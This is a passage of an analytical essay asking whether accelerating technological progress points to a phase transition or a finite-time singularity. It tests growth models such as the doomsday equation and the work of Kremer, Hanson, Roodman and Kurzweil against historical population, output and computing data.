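# Exponential Growth or Phase Transition: How to Judge Whether Accelerating Technological Progress Will Tip Over

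## Exponential growth, faster growth and phase transitions

Forecasters track technological progress with measures such as the computing power a dollar buys, output per worker, or the length of task an AI model can complete. A measure that rises by the same percentage every year grows exponentially, and its doubling time stays constant. Many forecasts assume that this pattern will continue. Some forecasters instead expect progress to pass a threshold after which its own products, especially AI systems that can do research, drive it forward and the old doubling time no longer predicts its pace. They often call this change a phase transition, a term borrowed from physics.

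An early record of this idea is *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial essay by the mathematician's friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about accelerating technological progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Later writers usually credit the remark to von Neumann, though Ulam does not make clear which of them said it. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is not well-behaved, often because it goes to infinity. Ulam gave no equation, and writers have used the word loosely ever since.

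*An overview of models of technological singularity*, by Anders Sandberg, lists nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. One is a "phase transition", a shift to new forms of organisation, such as artificial intelligences succeeding humanity. Another is "infinite progress", where the rate of progress in some domain becomes infinite within a finite time, though Sandberg says few people, if any, find this plausible. He complains that writers mix these meanings freely, and that critics then dismiss the whole subject as unphysical because they think every version involves a mathematical infinity. Forecasters need a definition of a phase transition that is narrower than a new form of organisation and easier to measure. A useful one is a change in the rule by which progress grows once some quantity passes a threshold, rather than more growth under the old rule.

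### Why an exponential has no knee

If a technology doubles every two years, the slope of its growth curve is always proportional to its level. The slope is therefore finite wherever the level is finite, so the curve is never vertical. The curve also has no special point, because every value is twice the value two years earlier, and halving the vertical scale makes the later curve look identical to the earlier one.

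People still see a bend. On a square chart that covers twenty years of this technology, the level rises 1,024-fold. The line stays near the bottom for most of the width and becomes steeper than 45 degrees about five and a half years before the right-hand edge. The position of this "knee" depends on where the chart stops, so it falls in 2000 if the chart ends in 2006 and in 2020 if the chart ends in 2026.

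The writer Kevin Kelly used this to object to talk of a coming singularity in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), an essay in his online book The Technium. He argued that anyone on an exponential curve who looks back sees a flat past and a steep present, and would have seen the same at any earlier date. The essay includes charts by Philip Winston. The first shows a curve that shoots up thirty years ahead. If the curve is extended by another ten years, the stretch that looked vertical looks almost flat, and a new near-vertical stretch appears at the end.

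Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose book *The Singularity Is Near* was Kelly's target, agreed that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere. But in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) argued that its effects change as the numbers grow. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, went from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Three later doublings, from 10 million nodes to 80 million, changed the world. That is a fair point, but it concerns what a given level of technology does to society. The rule of growth was the same in both periods, so a forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have predicted the number of nodes correctly.

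Theodore Modis argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that natural exponentials always turn out to be the early part of an S-curve, which rises, slows and levels off at a ceiling. The knee could then be defined as the point where the S-curve starts to fall below the exponential, which he places at about a tenth of the ceiling. This is consistent with the standard equation for an S-curve, in which the percentage growth rate at that level is 10% below its starting value. But this knee marks the beginning of a slowdown, the opposite of what people usually mean by the word, and nobody can locate it without knowing the ceiling.

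Kelly's objection holds for exponential curves, but it doesn't apply to curves that do have a special date, and some simple growth equations produce such curves.

### One equation and its three regimes

Economists, chemists and students of AI all use the same equation to compare kinds of growth:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of the technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, k is a constant that sets the pace, and r is the growth exponent. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r−1), which determines the three regimes. When r is below 1, the percentage rate falls as the level rises. When r equals 1, it is constant and growth is exponential. When r is above 1, it rises with the level, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. This growth is super-exponential, and for this equation its curve is a hyperbola.

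For any r other than 1, the solution, in the form that Karev and Koonin (2013), in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, use for populations of molecules, is

A(t) = [A(0)^(1−r) + (1−r)kt]^(1/(1−r))

Suppose three technologies start at level 1 and each takes two years to double for the first time. Fitting k to match gives the following.

| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
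|---|---|---|---|
| k | 0.414 | 0.347 | 0.25 |
| Level at year 1 | 1.46 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| Level at year 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Level at year 3 | 2.63 | 2.83 | 4 |
| Level at year 3.9 | 3.27 | 3.86 | 40 |
| Level at year 4 | 3.34 | 4 | no finite value |
| Length of the first three doublings, in years | 2, 2.8, 4 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 1, 0.5 |

With r = 2, the solution is 1/(1 − t/4), and the denominator is zero at year four. A date at which the equation gives an infinite value is called a finite-time singularity. Unlike the knee of an exponential, this date does not depend on when someone looks at the curve. Someone at year two and someone at year three would both calculate that it falls at year four.

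Early levels are a poor guide to which technology is heading for infinity. In the table, that technology has the lowest level of the three at year one. Exponents only slightly above 1 are even harder to spot. With r = 1.1 and the same two-year first doubling, the level at year four is 4.2, against 4 for the exponential, and hardly any real data series is clean enough to show the difference. Yet that curve also reaches infinity, at about year thirty. Sandberg similarly concludes from his survey that in most models even small increasing returns lead to radical growth.

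All three regimes also occur outside technology. Karev and Koonin report that short molecules that copy themselves in a test tube multiply with r near 0.5, because the finished copies interfere with further copying. World population fits r = 2 for much of its history.

Some economists have argued that only r = 1 makes sense for knowledge. If r is below 1, knowledge starts from nothing at a definite past date (in the example, 4.8 years before the start). If r is above 1, it becomes infinite at a definite future date. Both look absurd. Sandberg replies that this argument requires the equation to hold for all time, which is too much to ask of so crude a model. His reply seems right, since an equation can describe thirty years well and fail over three hundred. If anything, r = 1 is the more suspect assumption, because exponential growth requires r to be exactly 1, a condition economists themselves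 call a knife-edge.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects the level of a technology to actually become infinite. The model must fail before the singular date, when its value would become infinite, because some limit that it leaves out will take over. Until it fails, the model can still be useful if it tracks growth better than an exponential would.

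Deciding what A should measure is harder. Ord uses chess programs as an example. Their Elo ratings, the usual measure of strength, have risen by roughly equal amounts each year, which looks like linear growth. But Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds. Both scales are valid, so whether progress counts as exponential can depend on the choice of unit. The choice matters less for whether progress reaches infinity at a finite date, because if a quantity becomes infinite at year four, so does its logarithm. However, a score with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, can completely hide the difference between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity at a finite date.

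### What physicists mean by a phase transition

Water heated from 20 to 90 degrees stays liquid, but a little past 100 it turns to steam. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review of the physics of contagion, defines a phase transition as an abrupt change in a system to a state with different qualities as some control quantity varies. The change happens at a critical value of that quantity. Physicists detect it with a second measurement, the order parameter, which is zero on one side of the critical value and above zero on the other. *Thermodynamic efficiency of contagions* (2018) gives the example of a magnet, where the control quantity is temperature and the order parameter is the overall magnetisation. A hot magnet has no overall magnetisation until it cools below a critical temperature and its atoms line up.

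The order parameter may jump at the critical value, as the density of water does on boiling, or climb gradually from zero, as magnetisation does. Epidemics follow the gradual pattern and are the closest analogue to a research loop. Suppose an infected person stays infectious for ten days on average and infects R others in that time, where R is the reproduction number. Cases fall by about 1% a day when R is 0.9, but when it is 1.1 they rise by 1% a day at first and double every 69 days. If recovery brings no immunity, the equations in the review put the long-run share of people infected at zero for any R up to 1 and at 1 − 1/R above that, which is about 9% when R is 1.1 and half when it is 2. The threshold is therefore sharp, but a disease just past it infects a small share of people, and a technology that had just crossed a similar threshold might give an observer little to notice.

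The analogy between phase transitions and technological progress is loose in several ways. A physicist can hold the temperature just above or just below the critical value and repeat the experiment. In technology, the most likely control quantity is the share of research that machines perform. Progress itself raises that share, so nobody can hold it fixed, and history can't be rerun. There is also no agreed order parameter. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* points out that the line between phases is strictly sharp only in infinitely large systems. In a small population, an outbreak can die out by chance even when the reproduction number is well above 1. A real threshold in research would likewise be spread over a range.

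When Kelly reposted his essay in his newsletter, a reader objected that phase transitions are not about rates of change. The reader argued that they happen when the rules of coordination shift, even though the underlying variable moves smoothly. Kelly agreed, and added that such a transition could come any day, long before the "singularity". His original essay had already described the real change as "a change in the rules of the game". For a forecaster, the objection is half right, since a change of rules may not affect the growth rate at once, but if it never does, it is not a change in how fast technology progresses.

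### Three claims under one name

People who predict a phase transition in technology may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The mildest is a jump from one steady growth rate to a faster one. In the equation, k goes up and r stays at 1. According to Sandberg, the economist Robin Hanson sees economic history this way, with hunting, farming and industrial eras separated by fast shifts. Each era has a roughly constant growth rate, around a hundred times that of the era before, or more. The economists Philip Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that machines able to produce everything, including more machines, would raise the growth rate dramatically even if they did no research. Such a jump can have enormous effects. If a technology goes from doubling every two years to doubling every three months,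 it grows by a factor of 256 in two years instead of a factor of 2. But growth is still exponential after the jump, so the level remains finite on every date.

Ord thinks it plausible that automating AI research would move progress from an exponential at human speed to a faster one at machine speed. Doubling times would shrink during this shift, so anyone who estimated r from those years alone would get a figure above 1 and could wrongly extrapolate to a singularity.

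Another claim is that a feedback loop has passed its threshold, so that gains which used to fade now build on one another. I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" of 1965, in which machines design better machines, is an example. The arithmetic is the same as for an epidemic. If one unit of improvement leads to 0.9 further units in the next cycle, the chain dies out after ten units in total, including the first. At 1.1, each cycle's gain is a tenth larger than the last, and after sixty cycles it is about 300 times the original. If every cycle takes a month, this is plain exponential growth. Ord proves that a loop with a minimum cycle time cannot reach infinity by any finite date, however much each cycle adds. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, notes that larger gains in one generation do not necessarily make the next one come sooner, so forecasters cannot assume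 that cycles will shorten as gains grow.

The strongest claim is that growth is heading towards a finite-time singularity, which requires r above 1 in the equation. Trammell and Korinek distinguish this "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time, from a "Type I" explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) observes that people now call any rapid take-off a "singularity", including exponential growth, which has no singularity in the mathematical sense.

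A jump in the growth rate therefore does not imply a singularity, and neither does a reproduction number above 1. Nor does a singularity imply a phase transition. A technology with r = 2 follows the same equation in its slow first year as in its fast last month, so on the definition above it undergoes no phase transition while the equation holds. The rule changes at the end, when the equation breaks down. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, use "phase transition" in this sense. They treat a singularity in a fitted curve as an idealisation that signals a coming change of regime, and they expect the real curve to round off before reaching the singularity.

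*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) seems to deny any phase transition. It argues that a technological singularity would continue an "exponential and accelerating" rise in complexity that began with evolution, rather than introduce a new dynamic. But if that rise has been strictly exponential, continuing it leads to no singularity, and one could come only through a change in the growth rule. If the rise has been accelerating in the sense that the percentage rate itself has increased all along, the trend may already imply a singular date without any change of rule. Deciding which is true requires estimating r from the historical record.

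## Testing long-run history for a rising growth rate

The simplest way to estimate r is to plot a series' percentage growth rate against its level on logarithmic axes. If growth follows dA/dt = kA^r, the plot is a straight line with a slope of r − 1, which is flat for exponential growth and rises for hyperbolic growth. A chain of exponentials, each faster than the last, looks like a staircase.

Some writers instead plot the level against the years left until a supposed singularity. That chart is less trustworthy because an analyst can shift the date until the points line up. A hyperbola forms a straight line on it only if the date is right, and changing the date moves the most recent points the most.

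The next step is to fit all three curves. An exponential has two adjustable numbers, a hyperbola has three, and a chain of three exponentials has at least six, so the chain will usually fit the points most closely even if growth didn't follow that pattern. A fairer test is to fit each curve to the data before some date and see how well it predicts the later data.

Only the records of world population and world output go back far enough to test whether the growth rate has risen over the long run. Before about 1800 they are almost the same series, because most people lived close to subsistence and economists estimate ancient output largely from the number of people. Neither measures technology directly, but population can stand in for it in early periods because better farming fed more people.

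### The doomsday equation

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal Science. They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The hyperbola that fitted them best was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The typical gap between the curve and the data was about 7%. In the terms used here, r is 2.01. Each doubling takes about half of the time that remains, which was 34 years in 1960 and would have been six months in November 2025. The denominator reaches zero on 13 November 2026. The three presumably chose the exact day in jest, since they gave the date a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

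Their explanation was that people can communicate. Animals compete for food, so a crowded population grows more slowly, but people who communicate can act as one team playing against nature, and a bigger team plays better. The three also tried a rough version of the test on left-out data. They estimated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

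As of December 2026, the date has passed. The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates up to 2025, in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For more than thirty years the formula predicted too few people. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in Science called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. *End of the world in 2026?* says population departed from the formula around 2000. By 2025 the formula's prediction was nearly twelve times the actual population. Even if the singularity is moved to 2032, the end of its margin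 of error, the formula gives about 25 billion people for 2025.

A forecaster who tracked the growth rate would have noticed population departing from the formula a decade or more before one who tracked its level. The formula requires growth of 2.1% a year in 1980 and 2.7% in 1990, but the actual rate averaged 1.8% over that decade and was already lower than in the 1960s. Population was still above the level the formula predicted only because it had grown so fast before.

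A hyperbola is also easy to refit with a later date after its prediction fails. *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a singularity around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17 instead of 0.99, also fits the data reasonably well. If the date can move 70 years and the curve still fits, the fit gave little reason to trust the original date.

### More people, more ideas

The 1960 paper had no economics in it. Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied some. In his simplest model, output depends on technology A and population p, with the amount of land fixed:

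Y = A p^α

Here α is below 1, so extra workers on the same land add less and less. Income per person is A p^(α−1), which falls as population rises. Following Malthus, Kremer assumes that people multiply until income falls to some fixed level ȳ. Better technology therefore ends up as more people rather than richer people:

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

He also assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use each invention. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to the number of people, with g standing for research productivity per person:

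(dA/dt)/A = gp

The population equation implies that population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, in percentage terms. Putting the two together gives

(dp/dt)/p = gp/(1−α)

and therefore r = 2. Twice as many people have twice as many ideas a year, so technology, food and population all grow at twice the percentage rate.

The result does not depend on the exact assumptions. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, and α is two-thirds, r falls to about 1.67 and growth still tends to infinity, though less abruptly.

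Kremer tested the model on 37 population estimates from one million BC to 1990. If growth were exponential, the growth rate would be unrelated to population size. He found that each extra billion people was associated with an annual growth rate about half a percentage point higher, and that the fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin, as the model requires. The table gives a selection of his data. If r is 2, its last column should be constant.

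| Period starting | Population (millions) | Growth (% a year) | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 1.1 |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034 | 6.7 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14 | 2.8 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056 | 0.3 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 | 0.7 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.6 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

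The column is fairly steady from 1000 to 1960, but before that it varies by a factor of about twenty. This variation barely affects the regression because the early growth rates are all tiny in absolute terms. Most of the support for r = 2 therefore comes from recent centuries.

Kremer's other test compares regions rather than periods. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. All had started with similar technology, so the regions with more land, and hence more people, should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania, where people had no boomerangs or stone tools with handles. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years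 earlier. Kremer calculates that the four inhabited regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, or one in 120 if Flinders Island is included.

This is good evidence that more people produce more ideas, although there are only five regions and they differed in more than size. It is weaker evidence for the equation. The model reproduces the Old World's population density in 1500 only if growth responds to population about six times more strongly than it does in the time series. Even then, it predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, compared with an estimate of 0.36.

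### Why the loop broke

World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Kremer's fuller model explains this decline, which famine did not cause, by dropping the assumption that population adjusts instantly. Population can only grow so fast, and once technology outpaces it, income per person starts to rise. Extra income means more surviving children when incomes are low, but when incomes are high, more output no longer produces more people. Parents then have fewer children because time spent raising them costs more in lost wages and because they spend more on each child's education.

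The doomsday paper assumed that stopping population growth would require society to deliberately limit families to just over two children. Average fertility has since fallen to about that level without any worldwide policy.

This break was a phase transition as defined here, because the rule for growth changed once income passed a threshold, but it slowed growth down. There was no sign of it in two thousand years of population figures, and a forecaster could have predicted it only by asking whether each link in the loop would hold. Kremer did ask, but 25 years after the peak, so his model explains the break rather than predicting it.

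Output could have kept accelerating after the break, because a richer world can spend more on research even if it has fewer children. So far, though, its growth has slowed too. A commentator quoted in *Hyperbolic growth* notes that the world economy grew by about 6% a year in 1965 and by about 3.5% a year three doublings later, a decline that seems to have no precedent. Acceleration could resume if something else replaced population in the loop, and AI systems that do research are the obvious candidate.

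### A chain of exponentials

The main alternative to the hyperbola is a history of separate eras, each with its own steady growth rate. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) fits such a history to 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC. In his preferred version, output doubles every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. The switch to farming is sharp and comes around 4900 BC, but the switch to industry is so gradual that it reaches its halfway point only in 2020. This version has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004.

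Hanson suggests that a faster kind of growth becomes possible only once the economy is large or advanced enough. The faster growth begins in a small sector and speeds up the whole economy only when that sector has become a large part of it. In 1750, for example, world output took about a century to double, but the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since then. If this is right, the next transition should first appear in a sector that is still too small to affect total output.

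The historical case for a jump from one steady growth rate to another rests on two earlier jumps. The economy grew about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. If the next era brought a similar speed-up, the economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson puts the doubling time at days rather than weeks in another version of his abstract.

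The estimate is much less certain than it looks. Hanson also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials, which matches the past almost as well as the preferred version, with an average error of 1.8%. It puts the next doubling time anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years, depending on which earlier speed-up the next one resembles. The date of the next speed-up is no more certain. The preferred version gives 1976, 1996 or 2072, and the first two had already passed when Hanson revised the paper.

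He tested both versions on data left out of the fit. Using only figures up to 1900, the sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred version, which makes the more dramatic forecast, did worse, predicting 22-fold growth. Its parameters also imply that output should have doubled about every 13 years in the early twenty-first century, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

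### Adding chance to the hyperbola

Von Foerster's formula and Hanson's modes both describe history as a smooth curve with errors around it. Roodman objected that real shocks have lasting effects. A plague leaves fewer people to have ideas for generations afterwards, and an early invention speeds up later ones. In his model of world output, the growth rate depends on the level of output, as in a hyperbola, but random shocks constantly push output up or down and change its later path.

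He fitted it to estimates from 10,000 BC, when about four million people lived on the equivalent of $400 a year each, to 2019. The growth rate rose roughly with output to the power 0.55, so r was about 1.55. He then ran 10,000 simulated histories. Actual history stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, a very good fit. In some simulations the economy exploded by 3000 BC, while in others it still had not done so by AD 5000.

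Simulations that start from 2019 vary far less. Their median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side, and the chance that output never becomes infinite is one in 10^69. That probability holds only if the equation is true, so it doesn't measure the chance of an explosion in the real world.

Roodman tested his model at 14 dates from 1600 onwards. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data and checked where actual output fell among the simulated values. If the model were right, the results would be scattered evenly from the lowest percentile to the highest. Instead, output was above the 90th percentile in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and all four results since 1990 were low. These runs of misses in the same direction suggest that the model lacks something, since chance would mix high and low results.

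Recent growth has fallen well short of Roodman's fitted curve. The curve has output reaching $500 trillion in 2037, which implies growth of more than 6% a year by 2019. Actual growth had averaged 3.7% a year since 2000. On the curve, output rises by about two-thirds between 2019 and 2026, whereas growth of 3.5% a year would raise it by about a quarter.

Roodman does not expect infinite output either, and he tried adding a limit that the model had left out, the depletion of natural resources by economic growth. In a simulation with this limit, output shot up and then collapsed. He concludes that steady growth is not a safe default assumption. Economic models tend to be unstable when output can be invested in better technology, and most standard models avoid this only by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate.

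### Whether the early data can settle it

Roodman's model gave the industrial revolution a low probability, as one would expect if it was a real break. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) argues that the early data are too poor to tell a smooth hyperbola from a few separate transitions. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Even when he took such figures at face value and fitted the growth rate up to 1700, he got an r between about 0.8 and 1.5, a range that includes ordinary exponential growth. Giving more weight to longer periods raised r above 1, but only because of one data point, for 10,000 to 5000 BC.

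Garfinkel also points out that any lasting rise in the growth rate, even a single jump, will make this kind of fit give r above 1. For example, a fit to the whole series would give r above 1 for an economy that does not grow at all until 1700 and then grows by 2% a year forever. Kremer's strong result for the full series is therefore weak evidence on whether growth was already speeding up before the industrial revolution.

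He leans towards a break for other reasons. The industrial revolution began in Britain, while China, with perhaps thirty times as many people, saw little technological progress in the same period. This fits poorly with a theory in which larger populations produce more ideas. Earlier economies also drew nearly all their energy from plants and animals, which loosely limited growth until coal came into use. And barriers unrelated to size can hold a country back for decades, as they have in North Korea.

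In a comment on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 are unreliable and showed how much the evidence for acceleration depends on them. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase, which is believable, and the evidence for acceleration disappears.

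Christiano still favored continuous acceleration. Once the bad data is discarded, a forecaster has to rely on what seemed likely beforehand, and he thought one accelerating process was simpler than two sudden jumps. He added that three clean exponentials fit the better data since 1500 very poorly. Garfinkel replied that a single transition spread over a few centuries would produce the same gradual rise, and that new crops from the Americas had also increased population in that period.

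Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether r equals 2, even though any value above 1 leads to a singularity. Garfinkel agreed that whether r exceeds 1 is the more important question. His range of 0.8 to 1.5 doesn't answer it because the range includes values on both sides of 1, and better statistics are unlikely to help when the underlying numbers may be wrong by a factor of two.

Growth became much faster over the long record, which is hard to explain with a single exponential, but the record doesn't show that one value of r above 1 held throughout. In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calls the data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with acceleration. That seems about right for the period before 1960 but too generous for the period since.

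The dispute affects the date of another acceleration more than the odds of one. Garfinkel grants that the two past jumps, taken alone, suggest better than even odds of at least one more at some point. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* similarly argues that even someone who trusts none of the specific models should give some probability to another acceleration, because growth has sped up before. Neither argument supports a forecast for a particular decade.

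Total output may also be a poor measure of technological progress. The economic historian Anton Howes, another commenter on Garfinkel's post, pointed out that an astonishing advance in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have changed total output, because most of the economy was farming. A record of technologies and the intervals between them might reveal a change that doesn't show up in total output.

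## Testing whether new technologies arrive at shrinking intervals

Ray Kurzweil made the best-known claim about those intervals in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that any single method, or "paradigm", such as speeding up computers by shrinking the transistors on a chip, follows an S-curve. By the time it levels off, its products have helped engineers develop another method, which takes over and starts its own S-curve. He expected later paradigms to improve faster, because engineers would have better tools and investors would put more money in.

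A chain of S-curves does not have to accelerate, though. Suppose each paradigm makes computing a thousand times cheaper, which is about ten doublings of computing per dollar. If a new paradigm takes over every 20 years, computing per dollar doubles every two years on average, and growth is exponential. Growth is faster than exponential only if each paradigm delivers its thousandfold gain in less time than the last, or a bigger gain in the same time. A replacement can also come late, and Modis (2011) points out in *There will be no singularity* that successive S-curves are separated by periods of slow growth.

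Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. The machines belong to five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Exponential growth would appear as a straight line on the chart's logarithmic scale, but Kurzweil found that the line curved upwards. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

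Doubling times in this series shrank, but the intervals between paradigms did not. Kurzweil dates the transistor to about 1947 and the integrated circuit to about 1958, 11 years later. He expected engineers to reach the limit of shrinking transistors by 2019 and move on to three-dimensional circuits. Manufacturers now stack some chips in layers, but they still build them from integrated circuits, which have been the leading paradigm for more than sixty years. The doubling time fell from two years to one within that paradigm, so a faster turnover of paradigms did not cause the drop.

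### Why Kurzweil did not expect infinity

Kurzweil's model has two main quantities, the computing power that a dollar buys (V) and the world's knowledge of how to build computers (W). Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds total spending on computers, N, which grows exponentially at a rate c₄. New knowledge now depends on how many computers people buy as well as on how good each one is:

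dW/dt = c₂NV

The percentage growth rate of knowledge is therefore proportional to spending, so it rises exponentially too. The solution is a double exponential, with C standing for a combination of the constants:

W ∝ exp(C e^(c₄t))

This is the version in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. The 2001 essay starts from the same assumptions but contains an algebraic error, and the growth rate in its final formula rises only linearly.

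A double exponential grows faster than an exponential but never becomes infinite at a finite date. On Kurzweil's fitted curve, the doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950, 1.2 in 2000 and about eight months in 2050, but it never reaches zero. Kurzweil wrote that growth rates in his singularity "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". In the appendix he also considered a model in which knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its own level raised to a power above 1. Knowledge does become infinite at a finite date in that model, and he rejected it because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy.

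A hyperbola could still describe growth up to now, and the choice between the two curves depends on the assumption about spending. Sandberg questions why spending would rise on a fixed schedule, since better technology makes the world richer. If spending rose in proportion to knowledge instead, dW/dt would be proportional to W², a growth exponent of 2, and the model would reach a singularity, with knowledge becoming infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil also derives a double exponential from network effects, which add a term W ln W to the growth of knowledge. But Sandberg notes that raising the logarithm to any power above 1 brings the singularity back. Since such small changes in the assumptions determine whether the model has a singularity, theory can't settle which curve is right.

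### Whether information technology has sped up

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) offers a more careful test than Kurzweil's chart. It uses six series that measure data storage, data transmission and computing speed, some of them per dollar. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. Each series includes only record-breaking machines, so it switches to a new technology when that technology sets a record, as when magnetic tape and disks replaced punch cards, or chips replaced mechanical calculators.

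The researchers who first assembled the data fitted straight lines on a logarithmic scale and treated every observation as independent. Nagy and colleagues found that the errors were not independent and did not scatter evenly around a straight line. They allowed for errors that persist over time and fitted a family of curves equivalent to dA/dt = kA^r, where r = 1 gives a simple exponential. In all six series r was significantly above 1, so they could reject a simple exponential.

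They could not tell what should replace it. Besides the hyperbola, they tried Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of exponentials joined at a break. On a score that penalises extra parameters, the pair beat the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the hyperbola beat the double exponential in four, but the differences were too small to be conclusive. The curves nearly coincide over the period with data but diverge widely afterwards. Estimates of the date at which the hyperbola would reach infinity were too uncertain to use.

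The economist William Nordhaus, using his own measures of computer speed, had already found a major break around the Second World War. Nagy and colleagues did not treat their own two breakpoints as technological revolutions. They doubted that these would be useful for forecasting, because an analyst who allows one break has no reason to rule out another.

Chip data since then count against continued acceleration. In 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, told investors that the time between generations of its chips had lengthened from two years to about two and a half. Kurzweil had forecast that $1,000 would buy about 10^16 calculations per second around 2023. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a newsletter essay, estimates that the actual figure was two orders of magnitude lower, even on data that Kurzweil himself collected. If that is right, and his curve was accurate for 2000, computing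 power per dollar has since doubled about every year and a half on average, whereas his curve predicted that the doubling time would fall from 1.2 years to 0.9. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* extends the series for computing speed per dollar, and the result also looks like a plain exponential.

Choosing information technology as the example also favours the case for acceleration. In *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a LessWrong user complained that many technologies have broken the law of accelerating returns and that Kurzweil does not mention them. There is some evidence of acceleration in other fields, though. According to Sandberg, François Meyer and Jacques Vallée reported in 1975 that power, manufacturing, speed and typesetting had all improved faster than exponentially, through chains of smaller S-curves. They too expected this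 to end, either in gentle regulation or in catastrophe.

### Lists of turning points

Kurzweil also claimed that the rate of paradigm shifts across all of technology doubles every decade. To test a claim this broad, researchers have listed the major turning points of history and measured the gaps between them. The best-known list is by Theodore Modis, whose conclusion is the opposite of Kurzweil's.

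In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) collected 302 dates from thirteen lists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar" and one by a Nobel laureate in chemistry. He merged them into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, the complexity each adds is inversely proportional to the gap that follows it, so a milestone followed by a 50-year gap adds twice as much complexity as one followed by a 100-year gap.

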